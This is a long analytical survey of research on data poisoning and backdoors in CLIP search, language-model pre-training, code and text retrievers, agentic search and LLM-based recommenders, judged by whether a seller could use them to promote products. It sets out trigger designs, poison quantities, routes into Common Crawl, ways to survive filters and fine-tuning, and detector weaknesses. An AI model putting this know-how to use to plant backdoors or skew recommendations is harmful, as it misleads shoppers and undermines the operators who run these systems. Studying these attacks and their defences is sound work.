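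| Defence | "zx", CC3M | Sentence, CC3M | "zx", YFCC | Sentence, YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 98.7% | 70.6% | 79.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 90.7% | 86.6% | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| RoCLIP | 48.2% | 91.2% | 25.9% | 72.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 29.7% | 61.0% | 23.5% | 41.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that their attack bypasses all three defenses. That is fair for CleanCLIP on CC3M but too strong for SafeCLIP, which cut the success of "zx" on that dataset by about two thirds. Even with SafeCLIP, a boat appeared in the top 10 for 68% of "zx" queries, and many shoppers look at ten results.

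The trigger is the main weakness for product promotion, because shoppers don't type "zx" or end a search with a polite request for high-quality results. The attacker would have to get the trigger into their queries, for example through an app that adds text to every search. Because honest captions almost never contain "zx", the experiment also doesn't show how many false captions an outsider would need to target a common word such as "red". It promoted boats in general, whereas a seller would want to promote one particular boat.

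### Reusing a poisoned model for search and re-ranking

In their June 2026 audit of reused CLIP models, Xiang and colleagues tested their own copies of ToxicTextCLIP and Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor. The patch backdoor worked in classification but almost never in text search.

ToxicTextCLIP also performed poorly. Adding the trigger to a search did not raise the target's rank, and in re-ranking the target fell slightly. The researchers conclude that poisoned captions don't give an attacker reliable control over how the model interprets a query.

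But the copies that Xiang and colleagues tested were much weaker than the original. In the kind of test the attack was designed for, Yao and colleagues' own model put the target in the top 5 for 99% of triggered queries. The best of the eight copies reached only 21.5%, even though it had a higher share of false captions. One likely reason is that Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished CLIP model, while Yao and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. If so, the audit is mildly reassuring for a shop that fine-tunes a clean CLIP model on web captions, but has little bearing on a model that someone poisoned from the start.

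The text backdoor that Xiang and colleagues built themselves, with the meaningless trigger "xbtd", did carry over. It raised the target's first-place rate by 52.5 percentage points in a search through 5,000 candidates and by 89 points when the model re-ranked lists of ten. However, they built it by changing the model's parameters directly, which a malicious model supplier could do but someone who only publishes captions on the web could not.

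### Teaching a language model to prefer a brand

AI shopping assistants run on language models, which learn from web text in a long first stage called pre-training and then become chatbots through fine-tuning. An outsider can influence only pre-training, so a product preference planted there has to survive fine-tuning.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested, among other things, whether poisoned training data could make a model prefer certain products. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They picked a favourite at random from each of 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers. The poisoned documents were made-up chats in which a user asked which product was better and the assistant always named the favourite. The attack needs no trigger phrase,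 so it can affect anyone who asks about the products.

After fine-tuning, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They used questions that had not appeared in the poisoned chats. The attack, which also covered false facts, still had a measurable effect, as did two of the other three attacks. One of those two made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, and worked even when only 0.001% of the text was poison.

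This is the most direct evidence that poisoned web text could make a model favour a product, but it is limited. A model can assign one sentence a slightly higher probability than another and still recommend either printer when a shopper asks for advice. The test also compared only two named products, while a little-known seller first needs the assistant to mention its product at all. And 0.1% of the training data is a lot of text, amounting to a billion tokens for a model trained on a trillion.

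A later result suggests that the amount of text is much less of a problem, because an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a particular share of the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

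In the main experiments, however, the poisoned models learned to produce gibberish after a set trigger phrase. Ordinary text contains no examples of a different response to the phrase, so adding more of it doesn't weaken the link, as with the patch on Carlini and Terzis's pictures. But a preference for one printer brand has to compete with everything people have written about printers, so the number of poisoned documents needed may well grow with the amount of honest text about the brand. The study doesn't test this, so it doesn't prove that 250 web pages can promote a product.

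### From a web comment to the training data

An outsider would need a way to get even 250 documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one possible route, comments on other people's web pages. Without posting anything online, they took a sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many training datasets, replaced existing comments with their own question-and-answer texts, and ran the pages through the filters that developers of open language models use.

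They multiplied three estimates. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. When a program extracted the main text of those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there. Then 5.5% of those survived the filters for spam-like text, language and quality:

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

An attempt to plant a comment on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so planting 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. On pages that have them, about 4% of planted comments would get through, so about 6,300 comments would be enough.

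The filters are a weaker obstacle than the 5.5% survival rate suggests. They evaluate whole pages and would have removed most of these pages anyway, since only 7.2% survived with their original comments. Removing duplicate pages made no difference, presumably because sharing a comment doesn't make two different pages duplicates. Checking for repeated passages might catch the comment.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. The rewriting destroyed gibberish and other unnatural poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims about brands and similar subjects. A product recommendation reads like ordinary text, so it has a better chance of surviving than a strange trigger phrase. But advertisements rarely reach the training data, because their content isn't in the plain text that crawlers collect.

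The estimate does not account for websites' defences. It includes every page with a comment system, although some systems require an account and a moderator or spam filter may delete the comment before the crawler arrives. The real figure is probably much lower.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Citroën and Renault or Boeing and Airbus. Poison made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. The models clearly shifted towards the favoured company, even when the poison looked like ordinary writing instead of a chat. But fine-tuning on clean chats removed most of the shift, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. If this trend with size continues, little of the shift would remain in commercial models, which are far larger.

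The researchers fixed the share of poison, not the number of comments, so their results can't show whether 250 comments would be enough to create a preference. If success depends on the share, an attacker would need many more. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, even the lowest share tested would mean about 200,000 surviving comments. At a 4% survival rate, the attacker would have to post about 5 million.

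### From the public model to the shop

Even if a planted preference survives in a public model, the shop's own training may remove it. How much of it remains seems to depend on whether the shop's data contradicts it. Clean fine-tuning almost wiped out the link between sheep captions and aeroplanes but hardly affected the link between "zx" and boats on CC3M. The two teams used different training methods, so the comparison is rough, but unpoisoned captions mention sheep far more often than "zx". Target's own logs must include many searches for "red" and "dress". An outsider's poison would therefore last longest on words that shoppers rarely type, where it is least useful.

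Even well-known facts can be vulnerable, though. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes tests in which researchers continued pre-training finished language models on text containing false facts. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. When all the new text was poisoned, about 100,000 tokens were enough to cause a visible shift. Accurate text from the earlier training gave little protection once the model was learning mainly from false text. This is a much greater risk for a company that updates its model on a small, unchecked batch of recent web pages than for a shop that trains on millions of genuine purchases.

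This kind of poisoning is also slow. Collecting COYO-700M, another picture dataset, took almost a year. Someone then has to train a model on the data and release it, and the shop has to adopt it. By then, this summer's dress may be out of stock. Brands last longer, so promoting a brand is a more sensible goal than promoting a single product. Buying expired domains shortens the wait because it changes datasets that are already in circulation. For a seller in a hurry, a better option is to publish articles that AI assistants can find when they search the web, which requires no training.

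The biggest obstacle to poisoning an ordinary word is probably the number of honest examples. In 2023, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.05% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or roughly 200,000. If one caption in a hundred contains "red", there are about 4 million such captions. Even if every picture the attacker controlled had one of them, only 5% of the "red" examples would be false. In the "red" experiment, a 37.5% share of false examples got the target into the top 50 for only a third of the queries.

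## Backdoors in text search: the "file" and "author" experiments

The "red" backdoor worked on queries that combine a picture with a few words, but most shoppers type their searches. Researchers have also planted backdoors in text-only search engines, using "file" and "author" as triggers. Those engines searched computer code and Wikipedia articles, not products. In the strongest result, a retriever returned one chosen article for almost every question that contained "author", although the attacker had not changed the collection it searched.

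### "File" in a search engine for code

Programmers often look for existing code by describing what it should do. A code search engine works like a product retriever, but it retrieves code instead of products. In 2022, Wan, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the training data of three such engines in *You See What I Want You to See*. They worried that an attacker could promote code with a hidden security flaw, which programmers would then copy into their own software.

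The data came from a public collection of 457,461 Python functions with descriptions. "File" is one of the most common words in the descriptions, occurring in about 6% of them. In the main test, the researchers took every training pair whose description contained "file" and inserted the same few lines of logging code into the function. These lines never run, so the function still works as before.

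They then took functions that ranked about halfway down the results for a "file" query, added the same lines and measured their new ranks. On one engine the average position rose from the top 50% to the top 4.43%, equivalent to about 44th in a list of 1,000. But 73% of the functions reached the top five, so the others must have ranked about 16% of the way down on average.

The headline figure comes from the worst of the three engines, which scored 0.19 on ordinary queries, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always comes first. CodeBERT, already trained on a large body of code, scored 0.93. On CodeBERT, the same poisoning raised functions only to the top 29%, and none reached the top five.

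The attack also depended on marking every "file" example. On the weakest engine, success fell steeply when some of them stayed clean:

| Share of "file" pairs with the added lines | Average position | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | top 14.0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | top 10.3% | 3.0% |
| 75% | top 7.9% | 11.1% |
| 100% | top 4.4% | 73.0% |

This resembles the gap between partial and full relabelling in the "red" experiment. When a quarter of the pairs stay clean, the model still learns that code without the added lines can match "file". Wan and colleagues note that anyone can publish code on GitHub, where such training sets come from. An outsider could therefore add some poisoned examples, but poisoning every "file" pair would also require rewriting other people's code.

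### Why the promoted code needs a mark

In the "red" experiment, every false example gave the same picture as the answer, so the model could learn to recognise that picture. The poisoned "file" pairs have thousands of different functions as answers, each correct for its description, and the inserted lines are all that these functions share. Training therefore moves "file" queries towards code that contains those lines, so the backdoor promotes a function only if the query contains the word and the function contains the lines.

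An attacker can use a mark to promote any item, including one that didn't exist when the model was trained. In a shop, the mark might be an unusual phrase in a product title, which a seller could add to each season's new dresses. Every poisoned pair is still a true match, so a filter that looks for mismatched pairs won't catch it.

But a rival who noticed the phrase could copy it, and a shop that identified it could delete it from every listing. The mark can also hurt an item in other searches. On the weakest engine, marked functions fell from about 48% to 83% of the way down the results for queries without "file". A dress with such a mark might rank well for "red" but near the bottom for "wedding guest".

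### Smaller marks and ready-made retrievers

In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced a block of pointless logging code, which is easy to spot, with a short suffix on a function or variable name. They asked computer science students to pick out the marked functions from a mixture of marked and clean ones. Students who had learned about backdoors in ordinary text scored 0.98 out of 1 on the logging code but below 0.5 on the suffixes.

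The suffix worked best when it suited the trigger word. For "file", fragments typical of file-handling code raised marked functions to the top 21% on average, while randomly chosen fragments left them at about 45%. In the main comparison, which covered three trigger words and two fairly strong search models, suffixes raised marked functions to the top 11%, compared with only the top 28% for the logging lines.

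Yet only 1.6% of the functions with suffixes reached the top five. Among functions that started in 11th place, just off the first page, 40% did. A seller whose product already ranks fairly well would therefore gain far more from this kind of backdoor than one whose product barely fits the search.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to deliver the poison. The attacker publishes an already backdoored retriever on a public site such as Hugging Face and waits for developers to download it. The retriever then supplies code to an AI model, which uses that code to write new code.

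This attack still needs marked items in the collection, so the researchers planted ten among about 22,000 functions. In the training data, they placed the marks where they fitted the code's meaning badly, so that the model had to rely on the mark itself. For "file" queries, at least one planted function reached the top five 50% of the time if the attacker knew the collection and 39% if not. The suffix method's rate was about 2% or less under the same conditions. The paper's headline figure of 51% is for another trigger word, "given".

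However, planting ten functions gives the attacker ten chances. With only one planted function, the top-five rate for "file" was 12%, the fairer comparison for a seller with a single product.

The AI model often used what the retriever returned. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the code, the share with security flaws rose from 18% without the attack to 39% with it. Another AI model judged the code and agreed only roughly with human reviewers, so the increase matters more than the exact figures. AI shopping agents also build their answers from search results, so they might similarly pass on results from a poisoned retriever.

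### "Author" and the cathedral

Xu and colleagues did not use the mark. Their backdoor promotes one document already in the collection, the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral in Italy. They planted the backdoor in two public retrievers, Contriever and a version of E5. Target's starting model also came from the E5 family.

The training set had 27,500 ordinary examples and 2,750 poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the question contained "author" and the cathedral article was the answer. Since the answer never varied, the model could learn the article itself, as with the Hello Kitty picture.

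The retriever worked for an AI agent, which searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The training loss adds up the rounds of such a search. With $x_t$ for the text that the retriever receives in round $t$ and $d^*$ for the cathedral article, it is essentially

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\exp\big(s(x_t,d^*)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{d}\exp\big(s(x_t,d)/\tau\big)}$$

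The first term keeps ordinary searches accurate. The second is the usual contrastive loss with the cathedral as the match, weighted by $\lambda$. Because the sum covers every round, the model learns to return the article throughout the search.

The researchers tested 1,000 questions from each of two public quiz sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. The agent answered each question twice, once as written and once with "author" inserted, and saw the top three documents in every round. The researchers scored each answer with F1, which measures how closely its words match those of the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

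| Retriever and questions | Article appears at least once, without "author" | Article in the top three in every round, with "author" | Answer quality without "author" | Answer quality with "author" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, HotpotQA | 2.6% | 100.0% | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 2.7% | 99.8% | 56.6 | 26.5 |
| E5, TriviaQA | 2.2% | 100.0% | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| Contriever, TriviaQA | 1.8% | 99.9% | 71.5 | 46.3 |

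With the trigger, the article also ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds. Ranking first is a far stricter standard than the top 50 in the "red" experiment, and the article had to outrank the rest of Wikipedia.

The share of false examples probably explains much of this. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the 27,500 clean questions contained "author", but they found the word in 0.8% of TriviaQA's questions and 3% of another dataset's. At those rates, the clean questions would include 220 to 825 correct "author" examples, and 77% to 93% of all examples with the word would point to the cathedral. A supplier who builds the training set can choose that share.

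The unpoisoned retrievers never returned the cathedral article for these questions, so the 2% to 3% without the trigger is a side effect of the backdoor. One possible cause is that the agent adds the trigger itself when it searches. If someone asks who wrote a book, the agent may well search for the book's "author".

The promoted article could be clearly irrelevant to the question. In one example, the agent had to name the helicopter that carries the US president. When the question contained the word "author", the cathedral article came first in all three rounds, and the agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions.

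### When the agent rewrites the query

An agent writes its own search queries and changes them as it learns more, so one might expect the trigger to drop out after the first round. In this system it can't, because the retriever receives the user's original question along with each new query:

$$x_t=(Q,\;q_t)$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $q_t$ is the agent's query in round $t$. Whatever the agent writes, "author" is still in $Q$.

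Other systems may pass on only $q_t$, and then the trigger works only if the agent keeps it when writing that query. An agent looking for the president's helicopter would probably drop a stray "author". But if a shopper asks for a red dress, the agent would probably keep "red" in every rewrite, because the shopper wants that color. If so, a trigger that expresses what the shopper wants is more reliable for the attacker than an unrelated word inserted into the question.

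### Ninety questions with "author" already in them

The researchers got the cathedral results by inserting "author" into questions. They also tested 90 questions that already contained the word, such as ones asking who the author of a book is. This second test used a different backdoor, which pushes useful documents out of the results instead of promoting a chosen one.

Answer quality was 14 to 35 points lower than with the unpoisoned retrievers. An ordinary question, typed with no help from the attacker, can therefore set off a backdoor in text search. The test doesn't measure whether the attacker's chosen document would reach the top of the results for such questions. It quite possibly would, but it might be harder to promote because the clean training examples containing "author" trained the retriever to return the right answers to this kind of question.

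### A poisoned retriever and an honest catalogue

In both the cathedral attack and the code-generation attack, the victim downloads a ready-made retriever. A shop that did this would run the model on its own catalogue, and the supplier would need no further access. The cathedral attack also doesn't require the supplier to add or change any documents, so the shop could check every listing for tampering and find nothing.

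The supplier has to know roughly what the target's text will be, because the model has learned to favour that text. This is easy with a Wikipedia article, which is much the same in every copy. But shops often write their own titles and descriptions, and Xu and colleagues didn't test how much the wording can change before the backdoor fails. A famous product would probably keep enough of its name to be recognisable, but a small seller's new dress may not have a listing yet when the supplier trains the model.

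A mark would solve the small seller's problem because the seller could add it to the listing later. Although it looks clumsier, the code search design may therefore suit an online marketplace better than the cathedral design, at least where sellers write their own listings.

### Grammatical mistakes as the trigger

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used grammatical mistakes as the trigger, so people can set it off by accident. Their retriever works normally on correct English but favours the attacker's passages when a question contains such mistakes. In one example, a question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid in the *Harry Potter* films contains two mistakes, and the retriever returns an advertisement for a fringed skirt.

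They poisoned 20% of the training pairs by putting mistakes into both the question and its correct passage. As in code search, each passage still correctly matched its question, but the model learned to match mistakes in questions with mistakes in passages. The attacker must therefore also add passages with mistakes to the collection. In the main experiment, they added 10,000, or 0.048% of the 21 million passages in a copy of Wikipedia.

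At least one of the added passages reached the top five for 9% to 52% of the faulty questions, depending on the question set, and for at most 1.5% of the correct ones. The cathedral attack did far better with a single existing document, but its supplier controlled the whole training process. Long and colleagues assume only that the attacker can poison the training data and add passages. They also used a program to generate the mistakes from patterns in students' essays, so the success rates might differ for questions that people really mistype.

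The top-five rate depended heavily on which counter-examples the victim used in training. On one question set, it was 3% when the counter-examples were the other passages in the same batch, 60% when they were all closely related wrong answers picked in advance, and 12.5% with a mixture of both. Some of the other passages in a batch also contain mistakes, so the model learns that mistakes alone don't make a match. It doesn't learn this from the passages picked in advance, which are mostly clean. Target uses both kinds of counter-example, so its setup is closest to the 12.5% case.

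Rephrasing each query before the search is a partial defence. It corrects most of the mistakes in the query, but it may also change the meaning. It would do little against the trigger words "file" and "author", because a good rephrasing should keep them.

### Why clean training failed here

In the image experiment, a few passes of clean training removed most of the backdoor. Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored E5 retriever for 5 to 30 more passes over 27,500 clean examples, with almost no effect on the backdoor. After five passes, answer quality on HotpotQA questions containing "author" was 25.5, compared with 25.6 before. Deleting the smallest 30% of the weights in most of the model's layers before retraining didn't help either.

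The two results aren't directly comparable because this test used the backdoor that hides useful documents and measured the quality of the answers rather than the position of a target. Still, the answers should have improved if retraining had brought back the useful documents. The researchers also tried a more elaborate retraining method, apparently on the cathedral backdoor, since the starting scores match. Answers to questions with the trigger stayed just as poor.

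What the models had already learned may explain the difference. The image model had never seen a correct "flower" example before the clean data, so it had a lot to learn from them. The "author" retriever had learned from 27,500 clean examples while the backdoor was being planted, and the examples used to clean it came from the same source and may have been the same ones. It already handled them well, so further training on them had little to correct.

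The clean data may also have contained few questions with "author". And the model may treat a stray "author" in a question about helicopters differently from the same word in a question about a novel. In that case, correct answers about novels would not remove the backdoor, although the 90 ordinary questions show that the model can't treat the two uses entirely separately.

If the first explanation is right, a shop is better placed than these figures suggest. Its logs would contain millions of pairs that the supplier never used, many of them with the trigger word and a correct product. None of these studies fine-tuned the cathedral retriever on fresh "author" questions, which would be the obvious test.

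### Finding the backdoor

Automatic filters for the training data did badly in code search. Wan and colleagues tried one that caught at most 27% of the marked functions. In one test by Sun and colleagues, a filter flagged 33% of the functions with logging lines and 35% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

A shop that downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, so it has to examine the model itself. Khilar's weight comparison needs a trusted version of the same model, which a shop could get if the suspect retriever was based on a well-known one such as E5. For most of the models in that work, the method had to pick part of the trigger out of 49,152 possible tokens. But those were language models, not retrievers, and the method does worst on common words like "author".

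Xu and colleagues tried seven detectors that look for unusual behaviour on questions with the trigger. The best came close to separating those questions from all others, though it did less well on the cathedral backdoor. An attacker can weaken this kind of detection before releasing the model while keeping the backdoor working. The researchers didn't run the detectors on a range of retrievers without backdoors, so we don't know how often a shop would wrongly reject one.

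A shop could also monitor its search results by counting how often the same product comes first across searches that share a word. This would expose the cathedral at once, but probably not a product that suits the searches and gets a smaller boost.

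## Experiments on recommender systems

The backdoors in text search all needed an attacker who could alter the training examples or supply the model. Recommenders are more exposed, because an outsider can add to their training data by opening accounts and acting like a customer.

In the experiments below, fake behaviour alone did little for obscure products. The clearest success came from combining fake customers with a mark in the product's title.

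### Counting fake visits

The simplest recommender is a table that counts, for each pair of products, how many visitors looked at both. A shop can use it to fill the "customers also viewed" list on a product's page. In a hypothetical example, a popular kettle's page has had 10,000 visitors and lists five other products, and a seller wants to get a new milk frother onto that list.

| Product | Visitors | Also viewed the kettle | Score |
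|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 1,600 | 600 | 0.150 |
| Toaster | 4,000 | 800 | 0.126 |
| Mug set | 2,500 | 400 | 0.080 |
| Descaler | 400 | 120 | 0.060 |
| Coffee grinder | 3,600 | 300 | 0.050 |
| Milk frother (target) | 100 | 4 | 0.004 |

If the shop ranks products by the number of visitors they share with the kettle, the descaler is fifth with 120. The frother has 4, so to move it ahead of the descaler, the seller needs 117 fake visitors who each view both the kettle and the frother.

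Ranking by shared visitors favours bestsellers, which share visitors with almost everything. A shop may therefore divide by popularity, as in the last column of the table. With $c$ for the number of shared visitors and $n_a$ and $n_b$ for each product's own visitors, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}}$$

Each fake visitor adds one to all three numbers. After $x$ fake visits, the frother overtakes the coffee grinder in fifth place when

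$$\frac{4+x}{\sqrt{(10{,}000+x)(100+x)}}>\frac{300}{\sqrt{(10{,}000+x)\times 3{,}600}}$$

The kettle's visitor count cancels out, leaving $(4+x)/\sqrt{100+x}>5$, so the seller needs at least 60 fake visits. Correcting for popularity roughly halves the number needed, because the frother has so few visitors of its own. Reaching first place would take 294 fake visits with the correction, compared with 797 without it.

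The seller could pick a less popular kettle. If all its numbers were a tenth as large, 13 fake visits would be enough under the simple count, even for a frother that shared no visitors with the kettle. But only a tenth as many shoppers would see the list, so the seller would need about the same number of fake visits per shopper reached.

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) reports tests on live websites of attacks that use fake visits to make a recommender associate one item with another. A shop can make such attacks more expensive by counting each account only once, or by counting purchases instead of views, though sellers can pay people to view or buy. Unlike the owner of a poisoned neural network, the shop can also undo the damage completely by deleting the fake visits and counting again.

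### Fake customers with ratings

Some recommenders predict how a customer would rate a product by averaging the ratings of customers with similar tastes. Suppose three such customers gave a product 2 stars. If a seller adds six fake customers who look just as similar and give it 5 stars, the prediction rises from 2 to 4. The fake customers affect the prediction only if they resemble the real customer, so each one needs a believable set of other ratings. The seller can have them rate random products or popular ones, which more real customers will have rated too.

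Researchers have studied fake profiles since at least 2004, when Lam and Riedl published work on them. Li and colleagues attacked a recommender that learns from a graph of users and items, and compared their method with a random attack from Lam and Riedl's work. The random attack used fake users equal to 20% of the number of real users, while their own method used only one fake user.

Li and colleagues report that linking this one fake user to the target items exposed those items to at least half of the targeted users in 99% of cases, while recommendation quality fell by about 5%. But they trained the recommender together with the program that designs the fake user, so the model had already learned to respond to it. Only an insider or a supplier could arrange that, so a seller who opens one account at an ordinary shop is unlikely to get similar results.

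### A mark in the product's title

Some newer recommenders use a large language model. The shop's software gives the model the titles of the items a customer has chosen so far and a list of candidates, and the model predicts which candidate the customer will want next. This gives sellers a second way to manipulate recommendations, because they write the titles.

Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, trained an LLM-based recommender to choose any item whose title contains a certain mark. They added the mark to the titles of several items and created fake users, whose click histories were either random or copied from real users. For each fake user, the training data gave a marked item as the correct next choice. The mark was the only thing these correct answers had in common, as with the logging code in the "file" experiment.

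Ning and colleagues illustrate the idea with the mark "5v", which a seller would add to "Camera" to make "Camera_5v". In their tests, they used the character code "U+0D2E", the word "Ethereal" and the sentence "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace", and placed each mark either at the end of the item's title or at a random point in it.

The experiments used data on music (LastFM), films (MovieLens) and computer games (Steam), but none from a general shop. Fake examples made up 1% of the training data for the main model, LLaRA. An attack succeeded if the model chose the marked item as its single recommendation (K = 1). The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three datasets and both positions, including the rates after two defences.

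| Mark | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | After rewording all titles | After P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character code | 0–7% | 96–100% | 2–10% | 0–0.1% |
| Word | 0–7% | 98–100% | 43–86% | 15–52% |
| Sentence | 0–6% | 98–100% | 13–56% | 0–9% |

The backdoor did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary recommendations. On the games data, the unpoisoned model picked the right item 40.5% of the time, and the poisoned models 43% to 47%. Accuracy also rose in most of the music and film tests, but judging by the percentages, these had only about 122 and 95 test users respectively, so a change of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

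Ning and colleagues attacked a second recommender, TALLRec, which answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a user will like an item. They trained it on 16 examples, one of them poisoned, and the mark changed its answer from "no" to "yes" in most cases.

### Who controls the trigger

In the "red" experiment, shoppers set off the backdoor by typing the word. If the trigger is instead a mark in the product title, the seller controls it and, as in code search, can move it to a new product without retraining the model. A mark in the title also works on customers who don't type anything.

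An insider could therefore sell the backdoor. Ning and colleagues imagine an engineer at a large shop who plants the mark and then sells it to merchants on the platform. The experiment doesn't show which product would rank higher if two merchants who bought the mark had products on the same list of candidates.

An outsider could also try this attack, since the poison consists only of marked titles and fake customers. Poisoning 1% of 20 million training examples, the size of Target's labelled set, would take about 200,000 fake ones. A much smaller share might be enough for a mark like "U+0D2E", which genuine titles almost never contain, but Ning and colleagues tested only the 1% rate on LLaRA.

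The near-perfect success rates also depend on the test setup, in which the marked item was always among the candidates. A large shop can't put its whole catalogue into one request to a language model, so an earlier stage has to choose the candidates. As with a poisoned re-ranker, the mark can't help a product that this stage leaves out.

### Finding the mark

A shop that suspects such a backdoor could reword every title before the model reads it. As the table shows, rewording breaks up a character code used as a trigger but often leaves an ordinary trigger word in place. It also lowered the accuracy of normal recommendations.

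Ning and colleagues built P-Scanner, a language model that looks for text that doesn't belong in an item's title. A second language model generates examples of such text to train P-Scanner and gradually learns to produce ones that P-Scanner misses. The shop then removes any flagged item from the list of candidates.

P-Scanner almost eliminated the character code but did much worse on "Ethereal", which could easily be part of a real title. On the music data, the word still worked 52% of the time when it came at the end. Sellers would presumably choose a word like this anyway, because it looks less suspicious to shoppers.

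With P-Scanner, accuracy in one music test without any marked items fell from 50% to 41%, so Ning and colleagues are generous in writing that it maintains recommendation performance. Product titles could cause more false alarms than those of music, films or games because they are full of model numbers and measurements. For example, a real phone charger may well have "5V" in its title.

### Better titles and fake histories

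In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) tested what a seller could do without a secret mark or inside help. Their attacker can edit the target product's title and open fake accounts equal to 2% of the real users. The attacker sees 20% of the real interactions, since some customers post public reviews, and can ask the recommender for a limited number of recommendations, but cannot see the model or the instructions the shop gives it.

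The attacker first builds a copy of the recommender to practise on. A language model generates possible versions of the shop's instructions. A program scores them, combines the best two, varies others and repeats this until the score stops improving. The attacker also makes small changes to real users' histories, records what the shop's recommender suggests for each changed history and trains the copy on those suggestions.

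Next, a language model rewrites the target's title in the style of items that the recommender already favours. "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" became "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". Most people would call the new title better, and an honest seller could have written it if the added details are true.

The other part of the attack uses fake accounts. The program starts each account's history with a popular item, then adds whichever candidate keeps the history most like a real one. The candidates always include the target and the bestsellers. As in the example of the kettle and the frother, this is meant to make the target appear alongside things that many people buy.

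Zhao and colleagues targeted five of the least popular items in each dataset. On Amazon beauty products, an attack with roughly 800 fake accounts nearly quadrupled the rate at which these items reached the top 10, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. But the dataset has 40,226 users, so this was an increase from about 4 users to about 16.

The attack did no better on the other datasets. On Goodreads, a book site, the targets never reached the top 10. They reached the top 50 for 0.066% of users, the same rate as with an older attack that only inserts punctuation into the title and uses no fake accounts. On Steam, the top-50 rate rose from 0.084% to 0.164%.

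Zhao and colleagues conclude that these recommenders remain highly vulnerable. But in their results, products that start with almost no customers appear hard to promote, even with hundreds of fake accounts. A product already ranked just outside the top 10 might gain much more, but they didn't test one.

### Promotion written into a recommender's memory

Some experimental recommenders keep written notes on every user and item. A language model reads the notes to make recommendations and rewrites the notes after each interaction, while its parameters stay fixed. *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) showed how a seller could get promotional text into those notes.

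The seller in the study can edit the description of one product and controls fake accounts equal in number to 5% of the real users, each with at most six interactions. The seller can't post reviews, see the notes or learn which model the shop uses.

In this attack, the seller asks a language model why people buy the bestsellers and rewrites the product's description around the same reasons. Fake customers then move from bestsellers to the product in steps that look natural. When the recommender system updates its notes, its language model may record that the product suits people who like the bestsellers, and later recommendations draw on that note. Unlike some web pages, which hide instructions to alter a chatbot's memory, the description contains no commands.

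This isn't strictly data poisoning, because no training takes place. But the effect can last in a similar way, since correcting the product's description wouldn't remove what the system has already written about other users and items.

Hao and colleagues first tested how far a planted claim could spread by writing unusual phrases into the notes on one invented user of a simulated CD shop. They removed this user after the first of five rounds. By the fifth, the phrases had appeared in the notes on 38% of the 100 real users, compared with 2% in a run without the invented user. The notes matched the planted claim for about a third of the users who had an item in common with the invented user, and for about 7% of the most distant users. A real seller couldn't write into the notes directly, so this test shows that claims can spread, but not how easily a seller could plant one.

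Hao and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon data for four kinds of product, using three versions of the recommender. Each of 100 users received a ranking of 100 items, and the targets were items with few previous customers. The table shows how often the target appeared near the top, with the range across the three versions. The last row, which isn't in the paper, gives the rate for a random order.

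| Products | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 11–18% | 37–55% |
| Films and TV | 7–11% | 24–38% |
| Car products | 9–19% | 27–55% |
| Musical instruments | 51–58% | 76–87% |
| Random order | 10% | 20% |

The main result is that the new attack had an average top-20 rate of 38.4% on the first two kinds of product, compared with 19.9% for the best rival attack in each setting. But a random ranking of the 100 items would give a rate of 20%, so the rivals did no better than chance. The new attack's average top-10 rate on those products was about 12%, only slightly above the 10% expected by chance.

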